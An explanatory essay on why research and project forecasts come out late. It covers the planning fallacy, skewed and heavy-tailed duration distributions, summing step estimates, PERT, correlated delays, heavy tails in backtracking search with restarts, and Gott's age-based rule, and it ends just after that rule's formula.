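# Heavy-tailed difficulty in research and why forecasts of it come out late

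## What do "heavy-tailed" and "late" mean here?

Research problems and large technical projects often take longer than their planners expected, and a few take many times longer. One reason may be that the time a problem takes follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long waits are uncommon but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Another may be that planners base their dates on only the steps they can think of. An event is late when it comes after its forecast date, meaning the forecast was too early.

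The best-known example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own work. *Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from his book, describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. About a year in, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

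He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, about four times its central estimate. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody used the textbook.

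Fox's first estimate was as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew how the other teams had done but did not connect it with his forecast until Kahneman asked. Forecasting from the details of the case at hand (so many chapters, so many weeks per chapter) is called taking the *inside view*. Forecasting from how long similar past cases took, ignoring the details of this one, is called taking the *outside view*. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view. Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, has since regretted the labels. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, he complains that people hear "outside" and think of an outside person, when he and Kahneman meant statistics on comparable cases, which an insider like Fox may already know.

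The story is weak evidence because it is one case and Fox relied on memory, with no written records. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast here a fluke. He makes the more modest claim that a well-chosen set of past projects gives a forecaster a rough idea of the answer.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the general error the *planning fallacy*. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, they observed that scientists and writers are "notoriously prone to underestimate the time required to complete a project", even with long experience of missed schedules. Psychologists now cite their 1979 paper of the same title for the term. Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the neglect of distributional data, meaning the spread of outcomes in similar cases. They argued that wishful thinking could not be the whole cause, because people often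 underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

In the modern definition, people commit the planning fallacy when they underestimate how long a task will take "even though they realize that similar tasks have taken longer in the past" (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016, *Backward planning*). Someone who is late on a kind of task that nobody has attempted before has made a bad forecast, but has not committed the planning fallacy, because there was no record of similar tasks to ignore.

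That distinction matters for research, where the record may not exist. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, for which a forecaster has little but the details of the case to go on. They suggested that forecasters can sometimes get around this by asking by what percentage a project will overrun, which makes very different projects comparable. Lovallo is more confident and says he has found some reference cases for every problem he has met. Wiese and colleagues think it is relatively rare for a class of comparable projects to be easy to identify. Their caution seems the safer starting point for an unsolved scientific problem, since the choice of comparison can determine the forecast.

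### Mean, median and mode

Suppose seven projects took 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 26 years. The *mode*, the most common value, is 2. The *median*, the middle value in sorted order, is 4. The *mean*, the total divided by seven, is 7, and only one project took longer than that. If the slowest project had taken 12 years instead of 26, the mean would drop to 5, but the median and mode would not change. A set like this, with a longer tail of high values than of low ones, is *right-skewed*, and its mean is usually above its median.

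Most durations have this shape. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future*, a chapter of their book on time predictions, report that they have yet to see a strongly left-skewed set of task times. No task can take less than zero time, and few have an upper limit. Delays also lead to more delays, because a longer project is exposed to more mishaps. Work on the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona began in 1883, and the church was only 15 percent complete in 1926, so it was still unfinished when a civil war and a world war began.

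Skew alone can make a forecast late. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with 1,000 morning drives to work. The most likely time is 30 minutes, the median about 37 and the mean about 40. The drive takes 30 minutes or less on only about 30 percent of mornings, so a driver who always forecasts the most likely time will be late on about seven mornings in ten, even with no bias in judging the traffic.

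Forecasters rarely say which of these numbers they mean. When the same researchers asked software developers what their time estimates had meant, 37 percent said the time if nothing unexpected happened and 27 percent said the most likely time. Only 5 percent meant the median, 9 percent meant a figure they were very unlikely to exceed, and 22 percent did not know. Some work therefore appears late because a manager took a developer's best case as a promise. We can tell whether lateness is a sign of error only if we know what the forecast meant, since a median forecast, for example, should be late half the time.

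### How heavy is a heavy tail?

A right-skewed distribution is not necessarily heavy-tailed. Telling the difference requires looking at the longest waits, and two functions make that easier.

The *survival function* gives the fraction of problems still unsolved after a time t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

where T is the time to solution. For Fox's teams it stays at 1 for seven years, falls to 0.4 by year ten, and then stays at 0.4 forever, because the teams that gave up never finish. Counting them changes the forecast. If the finishers were spread evenly over the three years, half of all the teams had finished only after about nine and a half years, close to the slowest time that Fox could remember.

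The *hazard rate* is the chance of solution in the next year for a problem still unsolved now. Its exact form, which IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives for the lifetimes of components, uses the density f(t), the rate at which solutions arrive at time t:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Engineers also call the hazard rate the failure rate, because the event they study is a breakdown. Here the event is the solution of an open problem, so a high hazard rate is good.

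Heavy tails are defined by comparison with the *exponential distribution*, which describes waits with a constant hazard rate. For example, a problem might have a 5 percent chance of being solved each year, whether it has been open for a year or a century. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential. Formally, for any μ > 0, the ratio S(t) / e^(−μt) grows without limit as t increases. The exponential distribution fails this test, so it is light-tailed even though it is right-skewed.

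Two heavy-tailed distributions are common in work on durations. The logarithm of a *lognormal* variable follows a bell curve, and the parameter σ (sigma) measures the spread of that curve. The *Pareto* distribution, or power law, has a survival function that falls as t to the power of −α (alpha), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. According to the formulas in *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions* (Bladt and Yslas, 2021), the survival function at large t is roughly e to the power of −x, where x grows in proportion to t for the exponential, to the square of log t for the lognormal, and to log t for the Pareto. The chance of a very long wait therefore falls fastest for the exponential and slowest for the Pareto.

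The table compares the three when all have the same median.

| Distribution | Chance of taking over 2 times the median | Over 10 times | Over 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 25% | 0.1% | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 24% | 1.1% | about 2 in a million |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |

The exponential, lognormal and Pareto distributions give almost the same probability that a project takes more than twice the median time. A project that takes more than a hundred times the median is practically impossible under the exponential, but happens once in 200 cases under the Pareto. Because the distributions differ mainly in how often they produce rare, very long projects, the tail is hard to learn from experience. In a set of 20 projects, the Pareto would on average produce one that took more than ten times the median. The lognormal would produce one in every five such sets,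 and the exponential one in every fifty. Most people who have seen 20 projects could not say which distribution they came from.

The order holds only for the far tail. A lognormal with σ = 2 has a 12 percent chance of exceeding ten times the median, compared with 5 percent for the Pareto. The Pareto's chance becomes higher only somewhere beyond a hundred times the median. For a forecaster concerned with delays of five or ten times the median, a distribution's spread can matter more than its family.

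The Pareto and lognormal also have different hazard rates. The Pareto's is α/t, which keeps falling. With α = 1, a problem open for 30 years has an even chance of staying open for another 30, and one open for 100 years has an even chance of staying open for another 100. The lognormal's hazard rate rises at first and then falls. Some statisticians use a stricter definition of "heavy-tailed" that excludes the lognormal. Under the criterion in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020), a distribution is heavy-tailed only if the expected remaining wait always increases with the time already waited, and the lognormal's shrinks at first. Nair and colleagues warn that people from different fields use "heavy-tailed" in several senses, and that early reports of heavy tails have often failed to hold up under better statistics, including claims about the structure of the internet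 and of power networks. Claims that research times are heavy-tailed need the same scrutiny.

### Three separate claims

People who argue that research runs late often conflate three claims: (a) that problems differ enormously in difficulty; (b) that the time a particular problem will take has a heavy-tailed distribution, given what is known about the problem; and (c) that planners leave steps out. Each could be true without the others.

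Difficulty here means the amount of effort a problem needs. Variation in difficulty makes a forecast uncertain only when the forecaster cannot tell in advance how difficult each problem is. A building firm may take on both garden sheds and airports, which can differ in work by a factor of thousands, and still predict each completion date well because it can judge the size of a job before starting. Researchers often can't do this, since a conjecture that takes one line to state may take an afternoon or a century to settle.

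Hidden variety can look just like a problem that gets harder with age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. He shows that it arises even if each item's hazard rate is constant, provided that the size of the rate is uncertain. Take a pool of problems, half with a 50 percent chance of solution each year and half with a 1 percent chance. In the first year about a quarter of the pool falls. After ten years nearly every survivor is one of the hard ones, and the hazard rate of the pool has dropped to about 1 percent, although no single problem has changed. (This two-part pool is not quite heavy-tailed in the formal sense. For that, the pool has to include rates arbitrarily close to zero.)

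A single problem can have a heavy tail even if all problems are equally hard. When solvers try their most promising ideas first, the chance of success falls as the good ideas run out, and if it falls fast enough, each problem has a heavy tail. A researcher cannot distinguish this from Ord's mixture by plotting how long a hundred conjectures stayed open. Showing that problems differ in difficulty requires records of effort, since a problem may stay open for decades because nobody worked on it. To show that a given problem has a heavy tail, a researcher needs forecasts made with the knowledge available at the time, compared with what happened, or a record of past problems that looked equally hard when people started on them.

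Missing steps are a separate problem from heavy tails, as the curriculum story shows. Every team that finished, as Fox remembered it, took between seven and ten years, so the slowest took less than one and a half times as long as the quickest. Apart from the teams that gave up, that record doesn't suggest a heavy tail. The two-year forecast was wrong because it left out what Kahneman lists afterwards: divorces, illnesses, and crises of coordination with bureaucracies. He adds that the first chapters were easier than the later ones, but that is a different kind of fault, because the plan included writing chapters and the team just allowed too little time for it. To measure how much planners omit, one has to compare the written plan with a log of what the team actually did, as psychologists have begun to do with small tasks in experiments. Conversely, a plan can be complete and still be almost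 no help in predicting the date, as when a mathematician's only remaining step is "find the right lemma".

The remedies differ as well. If a planner's projects all take about four times as long as forecast, the planner can multiply each forecast by four. This works only if they apply the full factor, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that people who add a margin for slippage tend to stay too close to their original figure. With the Pareto distribution in the table, a correct median forecast needs no multiplying, but one project in twenty will still take more than ten times as long as forecast.

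## How can a sound estimate for every step give a late schedule?

Planners usually forecast a large project by listing its steps, estimating how long each will take and adding up the estimates. The total can be much too low even if every estimate is fair, because the medians of skewed durations do not add up to the median of the total.

In *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson describes a project estimated at one week that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The estimate is sound because it matches the median, although the mean is 7/6, or about 1.17 weeks. Two such projects in a row have nine equally likely totals: 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. The median total is 2.5 weeks, but the two medians add up to only 2. The total tends to run over because a project that goes badly takes a week longer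 than estimated, while one that goes well saves only half a week.

### Ten steps in a row

The gap widens with more steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, done one after another, whose durations are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1 year and σ = 1. A planner who knows this and adds up the medians gets 10 years.

For a lognormal duration with median m:

mean = m · e^(σ²/2)

variance = m² · e^(σ²) · (e^(σ²) − 1)

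Each step therefore has a mean of about 1.65 years and a variance of about 4.67. Means of steps in sequence always add, and variances add when the steps are independent, so the total has a mean M of about 16.5 years and a variance V of about 46.7.

The chance of finishing within 10 years is harder to get. Rook and Kerman (2015), in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*, point out that the sum of lognormals has no closed-form distribution. A common workaround, which an engineer at Bell Labs was already using in the 1930s, is to replace the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance:

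s² = ln(1 + V/M²)

median of the total ≈ M · e^(−s²/2)

Pr(total ≤ t) ≈ Φ(ln(t / median) / s)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. In the example, s is about 0.40 and the median of the total is about 15.2 years, so the chance of finishing within 10 years is Φ(−1.06), or about 14.5 percent. This workaround is less accurate for unusually short totals than for long ones. The saddlepoint approximation in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014), which is designed for short totals, gives a chance between 12 and 13 percent. A planner who knows the exact median for every step in the example will therefore still be late about seven times in eight.

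As in the two-project case, the schedule runs late because slow steps add more time than quick steps save. A step in the quickest tenth takes about 0.7 years less than its median, and no step can save more than one year. A step in the slowest tenth takes at least 2.6 years longer than its median, and there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten steps is that slow.

What the planner writes down for each step makes an enormous difference to the total:

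| Entry for each step | Years per step | Total in the plan | Chance of finishing within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.37 | 3.7 | below 0.1% |
| Median | 1 | 10 | about 13% |
| Mean | 1.65 | 16.5 | about 58% |
| 90th percentile | 3.6 | 36 | about 98% |

Adding the 90th percentiles instead gives too long a schedule, since ten steps rarely all run long in the same project. About 25 years would be enough for a 90 percent chance of finishing.

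In *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) report four studies of how people combine uncertain quantities. Professionals with estimation experience gave totals that were inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks, largely because they just added those estimates together. This produced both overestimates and underestimates, and confidence intervals that were far too wide.

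A milder form of the effect appears in project records. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book chapter, *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future*, describes an information technology project with 443 tasks. More tasks came in under their estimates (215) than over (196), but the project took 3,130 hours against a forecast of 2,723, an overrun of 15 percent. If every task had behaved like a step in the example, the overrun would have been about 65 percent.

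### Steps that run side by side

Running steps in parallel shortens a project, but it makes the plan even more fragile if all of them must finish before work can continue. Suppose the ten steps all start together. The planner, using medians again, expects the whole set to take 1 year. Each step has an even chance of meeting its median, so the chance that all ten do is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In general, if F(t) is the chance that one step finishes by time t, then for n independent steps:

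Pr(all finish by t) = F(t)ⁿ

Setting this equal to one half gives a median of about 4.5 years for the set.

In a sequence, the planner can repair the forecast by adding means. That does not work here. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, tells how the mathematician Ray Fulkerson noticed this around 1962 in PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The US Navy had developed PERT to schedule the Polaris missile, and intended it for research and development, including "effort for which little or no previous experience exists". Its users drew the project as a network of jobs, replaced each uncertain duration with its mean, and read off the longest path through the network. Fulkerson showed that the result can never be too long on average:

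longest path using mean durations ≤ mean of the longest path

The two sides are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest. Otherwise more than one path could delay the network, and the calculation counts only one of them. The error can grow without limit as the number of jobs or their variance increases.

A schedule can run late even when the durations are not skewed. In Möhring's example, parallel jobs each take anywhere from 0 to 2 years with equal probability, so each has a mean and a median of 1 year. With ten such jobs, the slowest takes 1.8 years on average, compared with a PERT forecast of 1 year.

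### When the same cause delays several steps

Assuming that the steps' durations are independent is a strong assumption. If a laboratory is short of staff or a theory is wrong, many steps will be slow for the same reason. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of administration, which often takes a fixed proportion of construction time and so grows when construction does.

Suppose the logarithms of any two step durations have a correlation of 0.5. For the ten parallel steps, the chance that all meet their medians rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11. For the ten steps in sequence, the formulas in Rook and Kerman give the middle row of this table:

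| Dependence between the ten steps | Median total | Mean total | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Chance of taking over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15 years | 16.5 years | about 13% | about 4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | about 12.4 years | 16.5 years | about 39% | about 12% |
| Complete | 10 years | 16.5 years | 50% | 14% |

Complete dependence means that one cause sets the pace of every step, so if one step is at its median, they all are. Actuaries call such durations comonotonic. Their percentiles add, a fact Huang (2026) uses in *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables*. This is the only case in the table where adding the steps' medians gives the median of the total.

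Correlation between steps makes a planner who adds medians on time more often, but it also makes very long delays about three times as common. The mean stays the same because means add whether or not the steps are correlated. With the same plan and the same average delay, one team may be moderately late almost every time, while another is on time nearly half the time and occasionally decades late.

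### Where the bias comes from

A project will overrun a sound median estimate of its total duration, about 15 years in the ten-step example, only half the time. Skew produces late forecasts when planners add the medians for individual steps or report the most likely value. In the example, the most likely value is too short for 84 percent of steps, compared with about 70 percent of the morning drives described earlier.

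Skew can also make good forecasts look bad when they are judged by the average delay. If a project's duration is lognormal with σ = 1, a forecaster who always gives the true median will be late half the time, yet the average ratio of actual to estimated duration will be 1.65. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects with a median overrun of about zero and a mean overrun of 107 percent. The mean alone would make those forecasters look far too optimistic, even though the median shows no bias.

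### Do developers really estimate the median?

Bernhardsson thinks that software developers are good at estimating the median and bad at estimating the mean. He assumes that the ratio of actual to estimated time, which he calls the "blowup factor", is lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ that varies from task to task. He simulates three tasks, each with a one-week median, with σ of 0.5, 1 and 2. The median of the total is 4 weeks and the mean is 10.2, and the σ = 2 task contributes 7.4 weeks of that mean. The total has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 108 weeks, and the σ = 2 task by itself has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 105. He concludes that a planner should look for the most uncertain task, which may not be the largest.

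He then tested the idea on a dataset of software estimates and actual times he found online. The median overrun ratio was exactly 1 and the mean was 1.81, much as he had guessed.

The logarithms of the ratios deviated slightly from a bell curve, as one would expect if σ differs between tasks. Bernhardsson therefore treated each task's σ as a random draw from an inverse gamma distribution. This choice is convenient because the logarithms of all the ratios together then follow a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. The fitted distribution has a median ratio of 1, but one task in a hundred would take more than 32 times its estimate, and one in ten thousand would take more than 55 million times its estimate.

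The fitted distribution has an infinite mean. The mean ratio is the average of e^x, where x is the logarithm of the ratio, and e^x grows exponentially while the tail of a Student's t-distribution falls only as a power of x. This makes the mean infinite for every Student's t-distribution, however closely the data cluster around 1, so the result comes from the curve Bernhardsson chose. The records themselves had a mean of 1.81. At the fitted distribution's 99.99th percentile, a task estimated at one day would take about 150,000 years. Bernhardsson suggests that some tasks are essentially impossible, though he admits this interpretation is hand-wavy. He may be right, but a record of completed tasks cannot show that other tasks are impossible.

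He acknowledges the other weaknesses. He used a single dataset, assumed that tasks are independent, and excluded every task estimated at seven hours or less from the fit, because small tasks skewed the analysis and there was an odd spike at exactly seven hours.

Bernhardsson does not name his source, but that spike suggests the data very probably came from the British software company SiP, where staff had to account for seven hours every working day. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes 10,266 task estimates by 22 developers between 2004 and 2014. About 86 percent of the tasks had only one developer each.

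*Task estimation*, an engineer's account of another company's records, gives some independent support for the pattern. It reports that experienced developers' estimates matched the median actual time, and that actual times followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 1. The average task took about 1.6 times its estimate, even when developers consciously tried to correct for this. The company's data are not public, so nobody else can check them.

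### How far does this carry over to research?

SiP's figures don't carry over very far to research. Its developers often worked on something fairly similar to what they had done before, and they looked up how long the earlier task had taken. The company also split large requests into smaller tasks and cancelled the original entry, so some of the most uncertain jobs were never recorded as a single estimate and outcome. A mathematician who splits a conjecture into ten easier ones cannot be sure that their proofs will add up to a proof of the original.

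Extrapolating by size leads to an odd result. Jones and Cullum fitted this relationship to the SiP data:

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

According to this formula, tasks estimated at less than about two hours typically run over, while longer ones finish early. *The CESAW dataset* (2021), an analysis of 61,817 tasks from other software teams, found nearly the same curve, with a factor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.85 when times are in minutes. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, since estimates that happen to be too high are more likely to end up among the long ones. Extending the curve to a ten-year research programme would predict that it finishes far ahead of schedule, which is hard to believe.

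The CESAW figures also count only the time that people spent working directly on a task, which one contributor to that analysis puts at about 15 percent of the working week. The calendar date of a research milestone depends on what happens in the other 85 percent as well.

Bernhardsson suspects that research is more uncertain than ordinary software work. His 2022 follow-up, *σ-driven project management*, compares projects with σ = 1 and σ = 1.4, and likens the high-σ kind to a research lab. Both kinds have an even chance of finishing within the estimate, but 8 percent of the σ = 1 projects take more than four times the estimate, compared with 16 percent of the σ = 1.4 projects. If every step in the ten-step example had σ = 1.4, the mean total would rise from 16.5 to 26.6 years, while the plan would still be 10 years. He assumes these values of σ rather than measuring them, so they show how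 sensitive the total is to uncertainty, but they don't show how uncertain research steps actually are.

### What people mean by "an estimate"

The ten-step example assumes that every entry is a median, but few people mean their estimates that way. In the survey mentioned earlier, from Magne Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates*, only 5 percent of software developers had meant the median. Jørgensen paid 423 developers from fourteen companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate the effort for four software systems, then asked them which description best matched what they had meant. Developers disagreed even within a single company. Among the 166 at the company with the most participants, 35 percent meant the trouble-free case, 31 percent the most likely effort, 6 percent the median and 8 percent a figure they were unlikely to exceed.

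Jørgensen also asked 42 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and India, to estimate two systems and to give the probability of various overruns. For the simple system, 28 percent of the companies thought it more than 80 percent likely that they would exceed their own estimate, and for the complex one, 36 percent did. Only six of the 42 documented their estimates well enough for a reader to tell what they meant. If researchers do the same, their estimates for the hardest steps will be the most optimistic, but Jørgensen warns against strong claims from so small a sample.

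This seems to conflict with Bernhardsson's finding, because if developers mostly give the trouble-free time, fewer than half of their tasks should finish within the estimate. Developers who aim for the trouble-free time may slightly overestimate it and land near the median by accident. Or SiP's developers may have had a reason to be realistic, because clients saw their estimates and colleagues discussed the misses every week. A plan that combines several people's estimates may still contain a mix of best cases, medians and safe upper limits. Jørgensen compares the sum to "adding apples and oranges", and no single correction factor will fix it.

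### Simulating the whole project

The remedy is to estimate a distribution for each step and combine the distributions. A computer draws a random duration for every step, adds the durations along each sequence, and takes the longest wherever parallel steps must all finish. After thousands of repetitions, the planner can read off the median, mean or 90th percentile of the total durations. Early users of PERT already had this option. *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* applies it to project networks and identifies research and development as the area where durations are least certain. Planners still need simulation because, as Möhring explains, computing the exact probability of meeting a deadline is a problem for which nobody expects an efficient method, even when each job has only two possible durations.

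A popular shortcut is the PERT formula, which asks for a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value:

mean ≈ (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

The formula does badly when durations are strongly skewed. If the planner in the ten-step example uses the 10th and 90th percentiles as the minimum and maximum, as some software companies do, the formula gives 0.89 years per step, while the true mean is 1.65 years. The resulting plan of 8.9 years is even shorter than the plan made by adding medians.

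A simulation depends on the distributions put into it, and people tend to make these too narrow. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report, students gave time ranges for programming tasks and were 98 percent sure of each range, but the actual time fell inside only 57 percent of them. Past errors are a better guide than intuition. Jørgensen's *The world is skewed* describes an experiment with 19 estimation teams at a software company. The teams that first worked out how far similar projects had strayed from their estimates had a much more realistic view of the uncertainty than those that judged it in their usual way. The simulation also needs to include the dependence between steps. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen complain that people too often leave it out, which makes the simulated totals unrealistically symmetric.

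A simulation leaves out any step that is missing from the planner's list. If the planner lists ten steps and the project needs fifteen, the simulated mean is still 16.5 years, while the true mean is 24.7. Before it started collecting data, the team in *Task estimation* planned to rebuild the company's software in six months and took two years. At σ = 1, adding medians would account for a delay from six months to about ten months. *Task estimation* attributes part of the overrun to "scope discovery", meaning work that the developers learned about only after they had begun.

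## Why might the time to solve a research problem have a heavy tail?

The ten-step example assumed that each step has a lognormal duration. Research could produce heavy tails in at least three ways. Problems may differ in difficulty, delays may multiply, and researchers may commit early to an approach that cannot work. A fourth argument supposes that a forecaster knows only a problem's age, and derives a heavy tail from that ignorance.

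### Problems of unequal difficulty

Suppose that half of all open problems have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year and the other half a rate of 0.01, and that these rates never change. An easy problem takes 10 years on average and a hard one 100, so the expected wait for a new problem is 55 years. After 50 years only 0.7 percent of the easy problems are still open, compared with 61 percent of the hard ones. About 99 percent of the open problems are now hard, so the expected remaining wait is:

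0.011 × 10 + 0.989 × 100 ≈ 99 years

As in the pool described earlier, the hazard rate has fallen, here from 5.5 percent a year to 1.1 percent, although no problem has become harder. Half of the problems are solved within the first 18 years, so anyone who judges by the early successes will greatly underestimate the wait for the rest.

Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, found the same effect in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. In the pooled records, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. Within each plane, the times between failures followed an exponential distribution, but the rate differed from plane to plane.

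In the two-part pool the expected wait never exceeds 100 years, because no problem is harder than that. A heavy tail, as noted earlier, needs rates arbitrarily close to zero. The standard example uses rates λ that follow a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with a density proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ). Here α sets the shape and β is a number of years. A problem with rate λ is still open after t years with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over all the rates gives:

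S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α

This is a Pareto curve shifted to start at zero. Its hazard rate is α / (β + t), and for α above 1 the expected remaining wait is (β + t) / (α − 1). With α = 2 and β = 55, a new problem has an expected wait of 55 years, as in the two-part pool. After 50 years without a solution, the expected remaining wait is 105 years, and after 500 years it is 555.

The gamma distribution is convenient, but other distributions of success rates can also produce a heavy tail. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of language models making many independent attempts at each of 128 mathematical problems. On any one problem, the chance that all attempts had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. This chance, averaged over all the problems, fell as a power law. They proved that, under mild conditions,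 the average falls as the number of attempts to the power of −b if and only if the density of problems with success rate p per attempt behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. The tail therefore depends on how many problems are nearly impossible, and the number of easy or moderate ones doesn't affect its exponent. This makes the tail hard to forecast from a list of solved problems, because nearly impossible problems are the least likely to appear on it.

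The pool can have a heavy tail even if the individual problems get easier over time. Ord considers hazard rates that grow as t^m, with a scale drawn uniformly between zero and some maximum. The pool still has a power-law tail, with exponent m + 1. The heavy tail disappears only when the individual rates grow exponentially or faster.

### Delays that multiply

A problem's duration may also be a product of several uncertain quantities:

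time = number of steps × failures per step × time per failure

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities of similar size is close to a bell curve, so the product is close to lognormal. Three factors are not many, but the approximation is good if each is roughly lognormal to begin with. The variances of the logarithms add:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²

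Suppose each factor has a one-in-six chance of being more than twice its median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.69. The product then has a σ of about 1.2. A single factor exceeds ten times its median in about one case in 2,200, while the product exceeds ten times its own median in about one in 36.

Adding durations has the opposite effect. In the ten-step example, adding the independent steps reduced σ from 1 to about 0.4, because long and short steps partly cancelled out. A factor that applies to the whole project doesn't cancel out in this way. For example, if every experiment takes twice as long as expected, the whole programme does too.

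The three factors are probably not independent, because a hard problem is likely to have both more steps and more failures at each step. If they were perfectly correlated, σ would be about 2.1, and the product would exceed ten times its median 13 percent of the time.

A lognormal's hazard rate rises before it falls, so this mechanism predicts that a new problem becomes more likely to be solved each year for a while, whereas the gamma mixture predicts a rate that falls from the start. However, the central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution much better than its far tail, so durations may look lognormal up to ten times the median but not beyond that. If just one factor has a power-law tail, for instance, the product does too.

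### A wrong turn early in a search

Research is partly a search, and computer scientists, unlike historians of mathematics, can run the same search thousands of times. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran a program 10,000 times on one puzzle, a partly filled 11-by-11 Latin square, in which each symbol must appear exactly once in every row and column. The program made one choice at a time and, when it reached a contradiction, went back to an earlier choice and tried a different option. It broke ties between equally promising choices at random, so the runs differed only by chance.

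Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 percent had still not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80 percent of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5 percent were unfinished after a million. Gomes and colleagues fitted power laws to eight sets of runs and got values of α between 0.10 and 0.67. The mean of a power law is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the average for the Latin square did indeed keep jumping about as they added more runs. (A real search has only finitely many possibilities to try, so its true mean is finite but enormous.)

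Their explanation is that a few critical choices settle most of the others. In a timetable, once the awkward classes have a slot, the rest are easy to schedule. If the program makes a bad choice early and does not detect it, it may try exponentially many arrangements of the easy classes, none of which can work, before it revisits that choice.

A small model shows why this gives a power law. Suppose that each extra level of depth makes a dead end half as likely but four times as expensive to explore. A dead end n levels deep then has a probability of about 2^(−n) and costs about 4^n steps, so:

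Pr(cost > x) ≈ x^(−1/2)

This is a Pareto tail with α = 0.5. About one run in a thousand hits a dead end that takes a million steps.

According to *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, researchers at first took these heavy tails as a sign that many instances were exceptionally hard. Gomes, Selman and Nuno Crato then found the same tail in repeated runs on one typical instance. An instance that looked exceptionally hard may therefore have taken so long only because the solver made unlucky early choices, and the same could be true of a research problem.

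Giving up early and starting again with new random choices removes the heavy tail. If a run succeeds within a fixed number of backtracks with probability p, the chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. On a larger Latin square, the program failed about 70 percent of the time when allowed 300 backtracks in a single run, but about 0.01 percent of the time when it restarted after every 4 backtracks, with the same total.

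The cutoff has to be well chosen, though. On a logistics planning problem, restarting every 16 backtracks reduced the average search to about 1,900 backtracks. With a cutoff of 128,000 the average was over 300,000, and with a cutoff of 2 the program never succeeded.

Not every search has this kind of tail. Gomes and colleagues found none in puzzles with no solution, where the program must rule out every possibility whichever order it searches in, or with a program that repeatedly adjusted a complete guess instead of backtracking. For another program of that type, *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports that the Weibull distribution, whose hazard rate changes as a power of time, fits the running times of more instances than the lognormal does, though earlier researchers had preferred the lognormal. Restarts hurt every search method on one class of problem in the experiments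 of *Counting-Based Search* (2014).

A research field behaves like a backtracking program when its researchers commit to an approach whose flaw appears only decades later. A newcomer with a different starting idea then acts as a restart, and ten groups trying different approaches should do better than one group working ten times as long. The comparison is loose, because researchers who learned from the same textbooks do not make independent choices, and those who start over may throw away partial results that a solution needs.

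### Age as evidence

The astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. As Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, he reasoned that he had come at a random moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50 percent chance that he was seeing it in the middle half. In that case its remaining life was between one third of its age and three times its age, or between two and two-thirds and 24 years. The wall came down 20 years later. His rule in general form is:

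Pr(remaining time ≥ Y × age) = 1 / (1 + Y)

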